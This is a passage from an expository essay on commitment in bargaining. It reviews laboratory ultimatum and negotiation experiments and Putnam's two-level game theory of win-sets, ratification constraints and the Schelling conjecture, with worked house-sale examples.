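Chlaß and Miettinen think that reciprocity fits better. In the model they use, a player who can still get more than €6 after the other's move feels some goodwill. A player who can no longer get €6 becomes spiteful and will give up as much as θ euros to take one euro from the other. Suppose the proposer offers x, which is less than €6. Refusing costs the responder x and costs the proposer 10 − x, since the proposer falls from 12 − x to the €2 paid without a deal. The responder therefore accepts if x is at least θ × (10 − x), or

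x ≥ 10θ/(1 + θ)

Now suppose that the responder has committed to an amount c above €6. By refusing, the proposer gives up 10 − c and takes c away from the responder, so the proposer accepts only if

c ≤ 10/(1 + θ)

If θ is two thirds, the responder accepts €4 or more in the ordinary game, and the proposer blocks every commitment above €6. Both figures are close to what the students did. At a commitment of €7, for example, the proposer can deprive the responder of €7 by giving up €3, or 43 cents for each euro the responder loses. The less a demand leaves the other side, the less that side gives up by refusing out of spite, so a bound party should expect more refusals as its demand approaches the other side's reservation price.

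The model has one adjustable number, θ, which Chlaß and Miettinen chose to match the data, and it cannot describe everyone. When only responders could commit, about a fifth of their commitments stayed above €6, and some proposers learned to accept them. If every proposer had a θ of two thirds, none of those commitments would have succeeded.

The remaining explanation is that people care about how many real choices each side has. In the ordinary game, a proposer can pick among many splits, while the responder can only accept or refuse. A commitment narrows this difference, and if both players commit to €6, each can only accept or refuse the equal split. Chlaß and Miettinen looked for this motive with a questionnaire about moral reasoning. When only responders could commit, proposers who reasoned more in terms of equal rights asked for less, but this generosity shrank as the responder's commitment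 rose. Chlaß and Miettinen estimate that it disappeared at a commitment of about €6.

The questionnaire evidence is suggestive at best. It is a correlation, and the same kind of reasoning was initially associated with higher demands by proposers in the ordinary game, where it should have made them more generous. Chlaß and Miettinen suggest this happened because proposers at first saw the responder as the one with the power. A 2006 experiment by Armin Falk and Michael Kosfeld independently supports reciprocity, since people worked less hard for somebody who had restricted their choices beforehand.

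### Choosing how expensive it is to retreat

The students in Jena could not back down once they had committed themselves. In *Pre-Commitment in Bargaining with Endogenous Credibility* (Chen, Wang and Zong, 2023), each responder announced a minimum acceptable offer and decided how firmly to commit to it by choosing a penalty for accepting less. The proposer then made an offer.

The penalty works like the forfeit in Schelling's bet, so it makes the announced minimum fully credible only if it is at least as large as that minimum. Fewer than 40% of the responders chose a penalty that high. The others did worse as a result, because proposers gave way more often and offered more when the commitment was fully credible. A higher penalty also carried little risk, since a responder pays it only if she accepts less than the minimum she chose herself.

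The responders may have wanted to leave room for a deal in case the proposer would not go as high as their minimum. Chen and colleagues tested this by telling the responder the proposer's own minimum share first, and concluded that it was probably not the reason. Women and people who disliked inequality were more likely to choose the weaker penalties. People who dislike inequality may feel less need for a penalty because they would turn down an unfair offer anyway, although the proposer can see the penalty but not their dislike of inequality.

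These responders behaved the same whatever they knew about the proposer's commitment, whereas responders in Jena asked for a little less when proposers could also commit. Knowing that the other side might be bound seems to restrain people only sometimes, which is worrying if the models of incompatible commitments are even partly right. In both experiments, however, people who could choose a position that would take most of the gain rarely did.

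### A binding offer and a reason for it

The ultimatum game gives players almost nothing to argue about. In *On the influence of hard leverage in a soft leverage bargaining game*, Bolton and Karagözoğlu (2016) studied bargaining in which one side can make a binding offer and each side also has an argument for the split it wants.

The 172 participants, at Pennsylvania State University, worked in pairs, playing department heads who had to divide a salary budget. They read that in the past the better-performing department had received 75% of the budget. Each pair took a quiz, and the one with more correct answers became the high performer. The high performer could then point to the precedent, and the low performer could argue for an equal split.

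In one version, a high performer and a low performer exchanged offers and messages for up to ten minutes. In another, the high performer could also stop the discussion at any time and make a final offer that the low performer had to accept or refuse. In the last version, the high performer could only make a final offer.

| | High performer's average share of agreed deals | Talks that failed |
|---|---|---|
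| Discussion only | 55% | 1 of 29 |
| Discussion, with the option of a final offer | 60% | 0 of 29 |
| Final offer only | 64% | 2 of 28 |

Only 3 of the 29 high performers who had the option used it, and all three succeeded, with an average share of 69%. The other 26 pairs settled at an average of 58%, compared with 55% in the version without the option, so having it seems to have helped a little even when it wasn't used. When failed talks are counted, the high performers with only a final offer did no better on average than those with the option.

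The option had no visible effect on how the talks began. High performers opened by asking for about 72% in both versions with discussion, and low performers opened by offering about 46%. But when the high performer had made the first offer, the low performer's reply conceded 45% on average without the option and 54% with it. The low performers were responding to a threat that the high performers had not made and usually never made.

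Before the talks, Bolton and Karagözoğlu privately asked everybody what a neutral arbitrator would consider fair. High performers said about 66% for themselves and low performers said about 57%. The power to make a final offer changed how much people conceded, but their answers about fairness hardly varied with the bargaining rules.

The precedent seems to have made unequal demands easier to accept. When only a final offer was possible, high performers asked for 65% on average, and 7% of the offers failed. Bolton and Karagözoğlu compare this with an earlier ultimatum experiment by John List and Todd Cherry, in which proposers had also earned their role but no precedent existed. In that experiment, responders refused between 31% and 44% of the demands for more than half. The two experiments also differed in other ways, so the precedent may not explain the whole difference.

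To explain the results, Bolton and Karagözoğlu suppose that a few low performers refuse anything less than half, while the rest accept anything down to the 25% that the precedent gives them. If, for example, one in ten insists on half, a final demand for 75% succeeds nine times in ten and is worth 67.5% on average, so a high performer who can make that demand has no reason to settle for less during the discussion. Without that option, the two might agree on anything from 50% to 75% for the high performer. The model correctly predicts the order of the three versions, but it also predicts that high performers with only a final offer will demand 75%, well above what they asked for.

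Schelling thought that a negotiator needs a reason for standing firm at one figure and not at the next. In these results, the reason also affects whether the other side resents the demand enough to refuse it, so the negotiator has some control over how fair a demand seems. A buyer who has bet that he won't pay more than a certain price should do better if that price happens to match the price of the house next door than if he picked it out of greed.

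### Paying more if the talks fail

A party can also bind itself to prove something the other side doesn't know. Guerra, Lavie and Turrini (2025), in *Information-Signaling in Pre-Trial Bargaining*, tested such a device online with 2,041 people in the United Kingdom. A defendant had sold a defective phone and knew whether a court would award the plaintiff 150 points or 50. The plaintiff knew only that 150 was twice as likely. The defendant offered a settlement, and if the plaintiff refused, they went to trial, which cost each of them 30 points.

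In some versions, the defendant could promise to give a research fund an amount equal to the court's award if the case went to trial. Schelling's buyer pays a forfeit if he concedes, but this defendant pays if the talks fail. The promise makes trial worse for the defendant, so it doesn't help him hold out. It works only as evidence that he owes little, because it costs a defendant who owes 50 points much less than one who owes 150.

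The plaintiff's problem is that a defendant who owes 150 can pretend to owe 50. A plaintiff who was sure of winning 150 would settle for 120, the award less the cost of trial. A defendant who owes 150 can therefore pay 120 and be safe, or offer 20 and risk a trial that would cost 180. If the plaintiff accepts offers of 20 with probability p, bluffing does not pay as long as

20p + 180(1 − p) ≥ 120

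so p can be at most 37.5%. With the promise, a failed bluff costs 330, and p can be as high as 67.7%. The plaintiff can accept low offers more often without encouraging bluffs, which saves trials.

Every participant played against a program and knew it. Of the human defendants who owed 50 points, 31.8% made the promise, compared with 24.0% of those who owed 150. The difference is in the predicted direction, but the promise was weak evidence of how much a defendant owed. A plaintiff who saw one of these defendants make it should have raised their estimate of the chance that the defendant owed only 50 from 33% to about 40%.

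Human plaintiffs faced programmed defendants that followed the theory exactly, making the promise with every offer of 20 and never with an offer of 120. The plaintiffs accepted 19.4% of the low offers that came with the promise, compared with 13.9% of the low offers when defendants could not make the promise. Both rates are far below those the theory predicts.

The device also changed how plaintiffs reacted to defendants who did not use it. Plaintiffs accepted 92% of offers of 120 when no promise was possible, but only 86% when the defendant could have made one and hadn't. Guerra and colleagues call this signalling by omission. They emphasise that commitments reduce trials, but in the plaintiffs' data the device as a whole did not. The programs offered 120 in two cases out of three, so overall acceptance fell slightly, from about 66% to 64%.

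If this holds elsewhere, negotiators who refuse to bind themselves may lose some trust once binding is available to everyone, even if they have nothing to hide.

Guerra and colleagues also suggest that people were less concerned about fairness because their opponent was a program. They note that plaintiffs nearly always accepted 120, which left them no better off than a trial against a defendant who owed 150. But a plaintiff who wasn't sure what the defendant owed would have expected only about 87 points from a trial, so 120 was attractive even if concern about fairness hadn't changed. No plaintiffs in the experiment faced a human defendant, so it can't show that spite depends on having a person to direct it at.

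### Binding oneself to give, or to stay

Schelling's tactic removes a bargainer's option to accept less. Two experiments tested commitments that remove something else, and in both the bound party lost bargaining power.

Hoffmann, Mihm and Weimann (2014), in *To Commit or not to Commit?*, had 360 people in Magdeburg, Germany, bargain over a shared benefit. Each contribution gave both players 10 points and cost the contributor between 11 and 19, so a player lost points by contributing alone, but both gained if both contributed. Each player knew only their own cost. The first player proposed a payment from one to the other, and if the second accepted, both contributed and the payment was made.

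In half of the sessions, the rules bound the first player to contribute whatever happened. This cut the rate of agreement from 72% to 36%. The second player now received 10 points without agreeing to anything, so the first player had to pay for the second's contribution, which an unbound player could have asked for in exchange for their own. Few second players returned the favour, perhaps because they knew that the first player had had no choice.

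These figures come from sessions in which nobody else contributed after a refusal. When players could decide freely after a refusal, the difference shrank and was no longer statistically significant. Letting them also chat for three minutes beforehand made agreement more common with and without the commitment, and the difference was significant again. Hoffmann and colleagues had climate talks in mind, where the European Union has hoped that cutting its own emissions first will encourage others to follow.

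*Commitment timing in coalitional bargaining* (Kamm and Siegenthaler, 2022) tested commitment to a partner. Its 432 participants in Valencia formed small parties that divided 100 points by majority vote, and each party's representative shared its points equally with the members. In one version, the parties had one, two and two votes, so any two had a majority. The party with one vote was therefore as useful a partner as the others, and in theory it should be able to get 50 points by threatening to join the third party.

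In some sessions, parties could bind themselves to a coalition during the first minute, before anybody could agree on a division. Once bound, they could bargain only with each other. A third of the groups did this in the first round, and all did from the seventh round on. The bound parties then divided the points almost exactly in proportion to their votes, which gave the smallest party 33 points. When parties could commit to a coalition only once they could also agree on a division, they used the option much less, and results stayed closer to what one would predict from the threat of leaving.

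| | Part of a party's bargaining power due to its number of votes | Part due to the coalitions it could complete |
|---|---|---|
| No commitment to a coalition, or none until the division could be agreed | 37% | 51% to 54% |
| Commitment to a coalition possible beforehand | 69% | 19% |

By binding itself early, the smallest party gave up a threat in exchange for a guarantee worth about the same. It seems to have lost 17 points, but without the commitment it also risked being left out. If each of the three possible pairs is equally likely to form, an uncommitted smallest party gets 50 points two times in three, or 33 on average.

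Kamm and Siegenthaler argue that this explains why parties in real coalition governments tend to get ministries in proportion to their seats, a pattern that has long puzzled theorists. Parties usually choose their partners first and divide the ministries later. A party that still intends to use its other options should therefore settle the terms before it promises to stay.

### What the laboratory leaves out

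The stakes in these experiments were small. The median student in Jena took home €11, so a student could protest an unfair offer of €5 at little cost. Bolton and Karagözoğlu cite ultimatum games for $10 and for $30 that gave similar results, but a seller who would lose $1,000 by refusing might be more willing to accept despite his anger. Experiments like these probably overstate how often spite would defeat a commitment when the sums are large.

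The opponents were strangers who would not meet again in the same roles. A union that gives in to a bound employer this year will face him again next year, so it has a reason other than spite to refuse, which the seller of a house usually lacks. Someone who must keep dealing with the other side afterwards should be more cautious about taking four fifths of the gain than the students' behaviour alone suggests.

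In most of the experiments, everybody also knew the exact sum and what each side would get without a deal, which made it easy to find an equal split and recognise greed. In a real house sale, a seller who thinks the buyer values the house at $17,000 will see $16,000 as an even split and have no reason to resent it. Not knowing the seller's limit also makes it easier for the buyer to commit to a price the seller cannot accept. This hardly ever happened in Jena because everybody knew the limit.

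Software enforced nearly all the commitments and displayed them to the other side, so participants never had to convince anybody that they were bound, and nobody could buy off a third party or reinterpret the wording. The experiments therefore test the fifth premise with the second and third guaranteed. Chen and colleagues came closest to leaving the second premise to the participants. They let participants choose their own penalties, and most chose one too small to make the commitment hold.

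## Negotiators bound by the people they represent

Outside the laboratory, negotiators who cannot concede are usually bound by a mandate from a principal they answer to, such as a board, a legislature, a union's members or the voters. Schelling took many of his practical examples from this relationship. An AI agent's instructions are a mandate in the same sense.

### How a principal's limits become a commitment

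A legislature can bind a government just as a board that cannot meet for months binds the buyer's agent. Schelling considered American officials negotiating over tariffs or the uses of foreign aid. If they are free to make the best deal they can, their partners expect them to concede rather than let the talks fail. If a law fixes their position and Congress clearly won't meet in time to change it, they cannot concede. This kind of commitment satisfies the third premise unusually well because foreign governments can read the law and the congressional calendar themselves.

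Union officials can bind themselves by stirring up their own members. Suppose they want $2 an hour and expect the company to offer $1.60. Before the talks begin, they tell the members that the company can afford $2 and that negotiators who come back with much less must be incompetent. The officials would now risk their jobs by settling for $1.80, and management faces the threat of a strike that the officials, because of their own speeches, can no longer call off.

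An agent can also have his own reasons to hold out. Suppose the buyer promises his agent half of whatever the agent saves him below $17,000. The agent then earns nothing from a sale at $17,000 or more, although his client would gain $3,000 at $17,000. If the agent and the seller settle halfway between $15,000 and $17,000, the price is $16,000 and the agent earns $500. The buyer pays $16,500 in total, compared with the $17,500 he could expect by negotiating for himself. This works only if the seller knows about the fee. Even then, a seller who can telephone the buyer has little reason to deal with the agent.

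Schelling used a car insurance company as an example of an agent with different incentives. A private driver who threatens to sue after an accident is not very convincing, because suing is a nuisance. An insurance company has to carry out such threats to keep its reputation in later cases.

### Win-sets

The political scientist Robert Putnam turned these examples into a general framework in *Diplomacy and domestic politics* (1988). In what he called a two-level game, a national leader sits at two tables, one with foreign leaders and the other with legislators, party figures and interest groups. The negotiators reach a tentative deal, and each then takes it home to a principal, who can approve or reject it but cannot amend it without reopening the talks.

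Putnam defined the "win-set" as all the deals the home side would approve in such a vote. The vote may be informal. If a government agrees to spending cuts with the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the unions refuse to cooperate, Putnam counts this as a failure to ratify. The home side compares the deal with no deal, so people who think their negotiator did badly may still vote for it.

Suppose the buyer and seller of the house are now companies. Their negotiators would settle at any price from $15,000 to $20,000, but the buyer's board would approve nothing above $17,000 and the seller's board nothing below $18,000. Each bar shows the prices a party would accept.

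```
Price, $1,000s          15      16      17      18      19      20
Buyer's negotiator      =========================================
Seller's negotiator     =========================================
Buyer's board           =================
Seller's board                                  =================
```

If neither board has to approve the sale, the two top bars apply, and the price halfway along them is $17,500. If only the buyer's board has to approve, the possible prices run from $15,000 to $17,000, and the halfway price is $16,000. If only the seller's board has to approve, the halfway price is $19,000. Each board's veto helps its own company when the other board has none. If both boards have to approve, no price is acceptable to both and the sale falls through.

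Whether this is an impasse depends on why the boards refuse. If the house is worth $20,000 to the buying company and its board chose $17,000 only to strengthen its negotiator's position, the companies have lost a sale that would have benefited both. If the house is worth only $17,000 to the buyer and at least $18,000 to the seller, they have lost nothing.

The halfway rule is a simplification. Clark, Duchesne and Meunier (2000) use it in *Domestic and International Asymmetries in United States–European Union Trade Negotiations* and point out that it works only if the home side's veto doesn't make a deal less likely. They also note that the veto matters only when the home side is stricter than its negotiator. A board that would pay $19,000 doesn't help a negotiator who has already decided to pay no more than $17,000.

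Putnam thought small win-sets help explain why some negotiations break down. Britain and Argentina negotiated for years before the 1982 Falklands War, but one government or the other rejected several tentative agreements for domestic reasons. He writes that war became virtually inevitable once it was clear that the two countries' win-sets did not overlap.

### What makes a win-set small

The voting rule is one influence on a negotiator's bargaining power. Suppose the buyer's board members disagree about the most they would pay, with limits spread evenly from $16,000 to $20,000. The seller still accepts anything above $15,000.

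| Share of the board that must approve | Highest price the board would approve | Price halfway between that and $15,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Half | $18,000 | $16,500 |
| Two thirds | $17,333 | $16,167 |
| Everybody | $16,000 | $15,500 |

A stricter rule gets a better price here, but it also gives more power to unusual members. If one member would pay no more than $14,000, a unanimity rule prevents any sale.

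The United States Senate has to approve treaties by a two-thirds majority, so 34 senators can block one. Putnam concluded that this strengthens American negotiators but also makes other governments more wary of dealing with them. A dictator's diplomats are in a weaker position because they can hardly claim that the public would never accept a deal. A leader with firm control at home may therefore do worse abroad. Putnam saw the same effect inside Congress in 1986, when the House and the Senate had to agree on a tax bill. The final bill was closer to the Senate's version, and Putnam thought this was because Dan Rostenkowski, who led the House delegation, had firmer control over his members than his Senate counterpart did.

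The other main influence is how much the people at home would lose without a deal. Putnam expected two-income families to be more willing to strike than one-income families. He also expected large, self-sufficient countries to drive harder bargains and sign fewer agreements than small, open ones.

Disagreement at home can make a win-set larger. Putnam gives the example of two possible treaties, A and B, each of which needs a majority.

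| Voters' ranking, from best to worst | Divided country | Nearly united country |
|---|---|---|
| A, no treaty, B | 45% | 90% |
| B, no treaty, A | 45% | 0% |
| B, A, no treaty | 10% | 10% |
| **Vote for A against no treaty** | 55% | 100% |
| **Vote for B against no treaty** | 55% | 10% |

The divided country would ratify either treaty, so its negotiator can reach a deal more easily but is also easier to pressure into the worse one. The nearly united country would ratify only A, so its negotiator can convincingly refuse B but cannot make a deal if the other side finds A unacceptable.

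### The Schelling conjecture

Political scientists call the claim that a ratification constraint helps the negotiator the "Schelling conjecture". Humphreys, in *Strategic Ratification*, credits the name to a 1997 book by Helen Milner. He also points out a gap in Putnam's version, which is that a small win-set rules out some deals that would be bad for the negotiator but may rule out good ones too. A strict board removes only high prices when price is the only issue, but if the talks cover several issues, it could help or hurt the negotiator.

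According to Clark and colleagues, a 1996 formal model by Milner and Peter Rosendorff supports the conjecture only under quite limited conditions, while a 1995 model by Clark and Duchesne, which makes different assumptions about who knows what, supports it more broadly.

Many of these models constrained only one side. Tarar (2001), in *International Bargaining with Two-Sided Domestic Constraints*, let both sides be constrained. When each side knows how strict the other's constraint is, the conjecture holds in relative form. If one negotiator's constraint is tight and the other's is loose or moderate, the first gets a better deal than if neither were constrained, and the second gets a worse one. In the house sale, suppose the buyer's board will approve at most $17,000 and the seller's board requires at least $16,000. The price halfway between these limits is $16,500, which is still $1,000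 better for the buyer than the price without boards.

When the two sides do not know each other's constraints, Tarar finds that a constraint can have the opposite effect from the one the conjecture predicts. There is also an equilibrium in which agreement comes late and both sides end up worse off than if neither were constrained. A tight constraint can still help under these conditions, but not reliably.

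### A home side that can send the deal back

In most models of ratification, the domestic ratifier votes once and approves any deal it prefers to no deal. It therefore has no influence if it prefers every possible deal to none. Humphreys argues that real legislatures often have more power, because rejecting a deal can reopen the talks. He models two negotiators who take turns making offers and a ratifier who can refuse any deal they reach. No deal is the worst outcome for all three.

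Humphreys finds that the ratifier can still make a large difference. Suppose the seller makes the first offer, and he and the buyer both value a dollar in the next round at 90 cents now. The buyer's business partner has to approve the deal and will get 1% of the buyer's gain. His formula gives the following prices.

| Value to the partner of a dollar one round later | Buyer's side's gain | Price |
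|---|---|---|
| 90 cents or less | $2,368 | $17,632 |
| 95 cents | $3,276 | $16,724 |
| 99 cents | $4,541 | $15,459 |

The buyer gets the result he would get if he were as patient as his partner. A patient partner turns down a mediocre offer, knowing the buyer will make the next one. The seller foresees this and offers enough to satisfy the partner, although the buyer would have accepted much less. In the last row, the buyer gives his partner about $45 and gains more than $2,100.

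I doubt anybody could get so much from a 1% share. If the seller's offer left the buyer's side $4,400, the partner would gain only about $1.40 by refusing it, and a little boredom or sympathy would outweigh that. If he had no share at all, he would have no reason to refuse, and Humphreys shows that he would then have no effect. A larger share would make his refusal more believable but would take more of the buyer's gain.

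Humphreys also asks what kind of disagreement at home helps a negotiator. Suppose the buyer's wife has to approve the purchase and wants a lower price than he does. Her disagreement helps him, because any price that satisfies her also satisfies him. But if she wants the old garden furniture, which both men consider junk, the seller can win her approval by including it without lowering the price. In general, a negotiator gains when the people he represents are more extreme than he is on the issues that divide the two negotiators, and share his view on the issues where the negotiators agree.

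A ratifier can even hurt both negotiators. In one of Humphreys's examples, two parties settle two issues, each at a level between 0 and 1. Both want 0 on the second issue. On the first, party 1 wants 1 and party 2 wants 0. Party 1 cares five times as much about the second issue as about the first, and party 2 cares five times as much about the first as about the second. Both parties are very impatient, so if party 2 moves first, it can propose 0 on both issues and party 1 will accept rather than wait. The ratifier is very patient and wants 1 on both issues, so it would rather wait for party 1's proposal than approve this one.

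Party 2 has to offer the ratifier something, and it concedes mostly on the second issue, which it cares less about. It proposes 0.13 on the first issue and 0.42 on the second. Party 1's payoff drops from 9 to 8.3 because the concession comes on the issue party 1 cares about most, and party 2's drops from 10 to 9.7. Party 1 is worse off even though the ratifier has pushed party 2 towards party 1's position on the issue that divides them. Humphreys finds that the conjecture fails in his model only in extreme cases like this one, where the negotiators are very impatient and the range of efficient compromises is narrow.

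### Promises made in public

A government without a strict legislature can try to create a constraint. Schelling observed that before international talks, national representatives often make public statements that seem designed to stir up the public until it will accept no concessions.

In *Prenegotiation Public Commitment in Domestic and International Bargaining* (2005), Bahar Leventoğlu and Ahmer Tarar modelled negotiators who can make such promises and who face a domestic penalty for breaking them. A public promise gives a negotiator leverage. But when both sides would face similar penalties, they are in the same prisoner's dilemma as parties whose commitments can fail, and both make high public demands that no deal can satisfy. Leventoğlu and Tarar see this as a reason to negotiate in secret. In their later model of international crises, public promises again give leverage, but when both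 sides make them, one equilibrium ends in war.

These results depend on voters who punish a leader for backing down, and such voters may be less common than the models assume. According to *Domestic Politics and International Bargaining*, an Emory University thesis that combines a model with a survey experiment, citizens do not always punish a retreat. They support their leader's decisions more as the issue becomes more complex or more important to them. If so, a public promise binds a leader least in complicated, high-stakes talks, where earlier writers expected it to bind most.

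Voters may also look ahead to the next negotiation. Being harder to satisfy should help a hawkish leader get better terms than a dovish one, but in the model in *In the Shadow of Elections* (2023), this advantage can lead hawks to reject deals that would benefit both countries and, in extreme cases, to accept worse deals than doves would. One plausible reason is that voters value a hawk mainly for future bargaining, so a hawk who settles the dispute gives them less reason to re-elect him.

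### Real limits and claimed limits

Any negotiator can say that the people at home would never accept an offer. Putnam quotes an experienced British diplomat who called this "the natural thing to say at the beginning of a tough negotiation". Putnam expected negotiators to routinely understate their win-sets, the range of agreements that would be approved at home. Such statements are fairly plausible, since each side knows more about its own politics than the other does. Putnam also cites research on international crises which found that governments seldom tried to assess each other's internal politics, and mostly did it badly when they tried.

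At the 1978 Bonn summit, for example, the West German chancellor, Helmut Schmidt, agreed to extra government spending worth 1% of national output in return for an American promise to stop holding down domestic oil prices. In public Schmidt seemed reluctant to the end. Only his closest advisers suspected that he privately wanted the extra spending and could not have got it past his finance ministry and coalition partners without foreign pressure. Most American officials did not realise that he was using the talks to overcome opposition at home.

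A negotiator can give better evidence than his own word that the people he represents would reject a deal. Putnam mentions submitting a trial agreement for ratification to demonstrate that it would fail. Before the Bonn summit, President Jimmy Carter sent Senator Robert Byrd to explain to the Germans that Congress would not accept an immediate end to oil price controls. Carter then discussed his political problems with Schmidt at length and convinced him that decontrol was impossible immediately but possible by 1981.

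Carter needed Schmidt to believe that Americans at home would reject a weak deal but accept a better one. If the home side might reject any deal, the other side has less reason to make concessions. When a negotiator cannot deliver what he promised, Putnam calls it "involuntary defection". In the 1960s, American negotiators promised to abolish a customs rule called the American Selling Price, but Congress refused to approve the change. Congress responded to the resulting distrust with a 1974 trade act, which guaranteed that it would vote on future agreements without amending them.

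The house sale shows how such doubts can raise the price a seller needs. Suppose that the buyer's board has an 80% chance of approving any price its negotiator agrees to, and that the seller loses $500 if the board refuses, because he has turned away other buyers. A certain sale at $16,000 would gain the seller $1,000. To expect the same gain from the uncertain sale, he needs a price of $16,375. Putnam adds that a party in the seller's position may exaggerate its doubts about approval to get a better offer.

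The ideal board is therefore certain to approve $16,000 and certain to reject $16,100. Putnam calls a win-set with such a sharp edge "kinky", and thinks people find one more believable when the edge falls at an obvious figure, such as an even split. It is hard to believe a negotiator who claims that his board will approve exactly the price he is offering and not a dollar more.

### Evidence from real negotiations

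Putnam's cases include several in which negotiators used domestic limits openly. In the talks over the Panama Canal in the 1970s, the American secretary of state repeatedly warned the Panamanians that at least 67 senators would have to accept the treaty. In the 1954 talks between Italy and Yugoslavia over Trieste, the weak Italian government said it could lose the next election without a concession. The British negotiator later recalled that Italy played this card two or three times and that it "almost always took a trick". He had no obvious reason to flatter the Italians, but his account doesn't show what Italy would have got otherwise.

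The Panama case offers somewhat better evidence that the limit was real. The Carter administration had to offer public works projects and other favours to win over undecided senators, which it would not have needed to do if it had only been pretending to be constrained. The constraint helped Carter abroad but also made him give up something at home.

Clark and colleagues looked for a broader pattern in trade talks between the United States and the European Union. The two economies are similar in size, which makes them useful for studying other sources of bargaining power. The Union's negotiators answer to member governments, which answer to their own voters. Clark and colleagues argue that this chain of approval explains why the Union has often done well. They cite earlier studies in which it got better results from the United States than most other American trading partners did. They also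 cite Meunier's finding that the trade round of the 1960s clearly favoured the Europeans, who then had only six members, while the round of 1986 to 1993 was more even. If market size were decisive, the Europeans should have done better as they added members.

The pattern is suggestive, but European institutions and the issues under negotiation both changed over those thirty years. A study of 91 American threats of trade retaliation between 1974 and 1994 also found that the threats succeeded more often over time, especially against Europe. The Union's institutions can explain this trend only if they became less of a constraint in the same period.

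Clark and colleagues use the Uruguay Round farm talks as their main case. In November 1992, European and American negotiators agreed at Blair House, in Washington, on cuts to farm subsidies. France objected strongly, and in December 1993 the Americans accepted terms that were easier on European farmers. This fits Schelling's argument, since the Americans gave ground after a government behind the European negotiators refused to. But the Americans may have conceded because they were in a hurry to finish, as their authority to get a vote in Congress without amendments was about to run out.

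To separate these explanations, researchers would need cases in which a constraint at home became tighter while the stakes, the deadline and the parties' alternatives stayed the same. Such cases are rare, partly because governments choose when to involve their legislatures and publics. A government that expects difficult talks may stir up public opinion beforehand, so that tight constraints at home and a hard bargain appear together even if neither causes the other. Talks that fail early may also leave few records, and a study of signed agreements alone will understate the risk that constraints prevent a deal.

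The Jena experiment avoids these problems. Its responders committed themselves to a minimum, which resembles a visible mandate, but they had no principal to consult or blame.

### Who gets the gain

A mandate that improves the deal doesn't necessarily benefit the negotiator. In the model in Tarar's *Constituencies and Preferences in International Bargaining* (2005), a nationally elected president benefits from being constrained. Humphreys explains that the result reverses for a prime minister who cares mainly about a local constituency.

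In a simple example, two countries divide 100 units of some benefit. The home leader needs the votes of two legislators, each of whom would get 20 units for their district by blocking the deal. If the leader didn't need their votes, the countries would split the benefit evenly. Because the leader does, the home country has to get at least 40 units, and the countries split the other 60 evenly. The home country therefore gets 70 units instead of 50.

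| | No approval needed | Approval needed |
|---|---|---|
| Home country's total | 50 | 70 |
| Goes to the two legislators' districts | 0 | 40 |
| Left for the leader to distribute | 50 | 30 |

A president who counts every unit that reaches the country gains 20, while a prime minister who counts only what is left for her own district loses 20, even though she negotiated a better deal. The two legislators, who took no part in the talks, gain the most. On a related question, *Group Bargaining* (Yoo and Sethi, 2024) studies how the way a group bargains internally affects both its power over other groups and inequality among its members.

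A negotiator's own interests can also keep the principal from getting a deal. Putnam points out that a chief negotiator has his own veto, because he can refuse to bring home an agreement that his side would have ratified. In 1919, perhaps 80% of the American public and of the Senate would have accepted the Treaty of Versailles with certain reservations, and Britain and France could have accepted those reservations too. President Woodrow Wilson refused to consider them, and because of his refusal the United States never ratified the treaty.

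Putnam remarks that when negotiators are only dividing a fixed amount, a country might do best to send "a mere clerk" with no authority to concede. Diplomats evidently understand this, since they refuse to negotiate with people of lower rank than themselves. But a clerk would be a poor choice when a good deal depends on finding a trade that nobody at home had thought of. In the Bonn agreement, each government got a policy that a minority within it already wanted, and instructions written beforehand would probably not have included the whole package.

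## What a fixed position costs when the range of deals is unknown

A clerk who cannot concede helps his principal only if the principal has given him a good figure to hold to. Schelling's argument assumes that both sides prefer some deal to no deal (its first premise) and that the other side can meet the demand (its sixth). The house sale example mostly satisfies both premises because the buyer knows that the seller would take $15,000. A buyer who has to guess the seller's minimum can commit to a price below it and lose a good purchase.

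### One price for every seller

The risk can be calculated exactly in a simple invented example. A good is worth 1 to a buyer. The seller will not sell below his cost, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to a. The larger a is, the less the buyer knows about that cost. In the house sale, 0 stands for $15,000 and 1 for $20,000, so if a is 0.5, the seller's minimum could be anything from $15,000 to $17,500.

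The buyer can commit to one price, which the seller accepts if it covers his cost. Or the buyer can stay flexible, in which case both sides learn the cost and split the gain equally. As long as a is no more than 1, the flexible buyer gains (1 − a/2)/2 on average. A buyer who commits to a price p, no higher than a, gains 1 − p with probability p/a, so his average gain is

p × (1 − p)/a

This is largest when p is 0.5. If a is below 0.5, every seller will already accept a price equal to a, so the buyer offers that.

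| Highest possible cost (a) | Best committed price | Chance of a sale if committed | Buyer's gain: committed | Buyer's gain: flexible | Joint gain: committed | Joint gain: flexible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100% | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 100% | 0.75 | 0.438 | 0.875 | 0.875 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 100% | 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.75 | 0.5 | 67% | 0.333 | 0.313 | 0.5 | 0.625 |
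| 1 | 0.5 | 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.375 | 0.5 |

When a is 0.5, the committed buyer still buys every time, and his extra gain comes entirely out of the seller's share. When a is 1, half the sales fail. The buyer averages 0.25 with either method, so the seller bears the whole loss, and his average gain falls from 0.25 to 0.125. When a is above 1, some sellers want more than the good is worth, so the first premise sometimes fails, but the buyer's two methods still tie.

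So ignorance alone never makes commitment worse for this buyer. But the example assumes that he knows the range of costs and picks the best price for it, that his commitment is free, firm and visible, and that the seller accepts any price that covers his cost. It also assumes that flexible talks always succeed and end in an even split.

The choice of price matters most. Schelling's buyer committed to $16,000, which is 0.2 on this scale. If the seller's minimum could be as high as $17,500, only 40% of sellers would accept, and the buyer would gain $1,600 on average, compared with $1,875 from haggling. Committing to $16,000 beats haggling only if the buyer can rule out a minimum above $17,000.

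A buyer who is good at haggling also has less reason to bind himself. If he usually gets 60% of the gain, he should stay flexible once the seller's minimum could be as high as about $18,000, even if he would otherwise commit to the best possible price. But flexible talks sometimes fail, which favors commitment. If a is 1 and one in ten haggled sales falls through, the flexible buyer's gain drops to 0.225, below the committed buyer's 0.25. The joint gain is still higher with flexible talks as long as fewer than a quarter of them fail.

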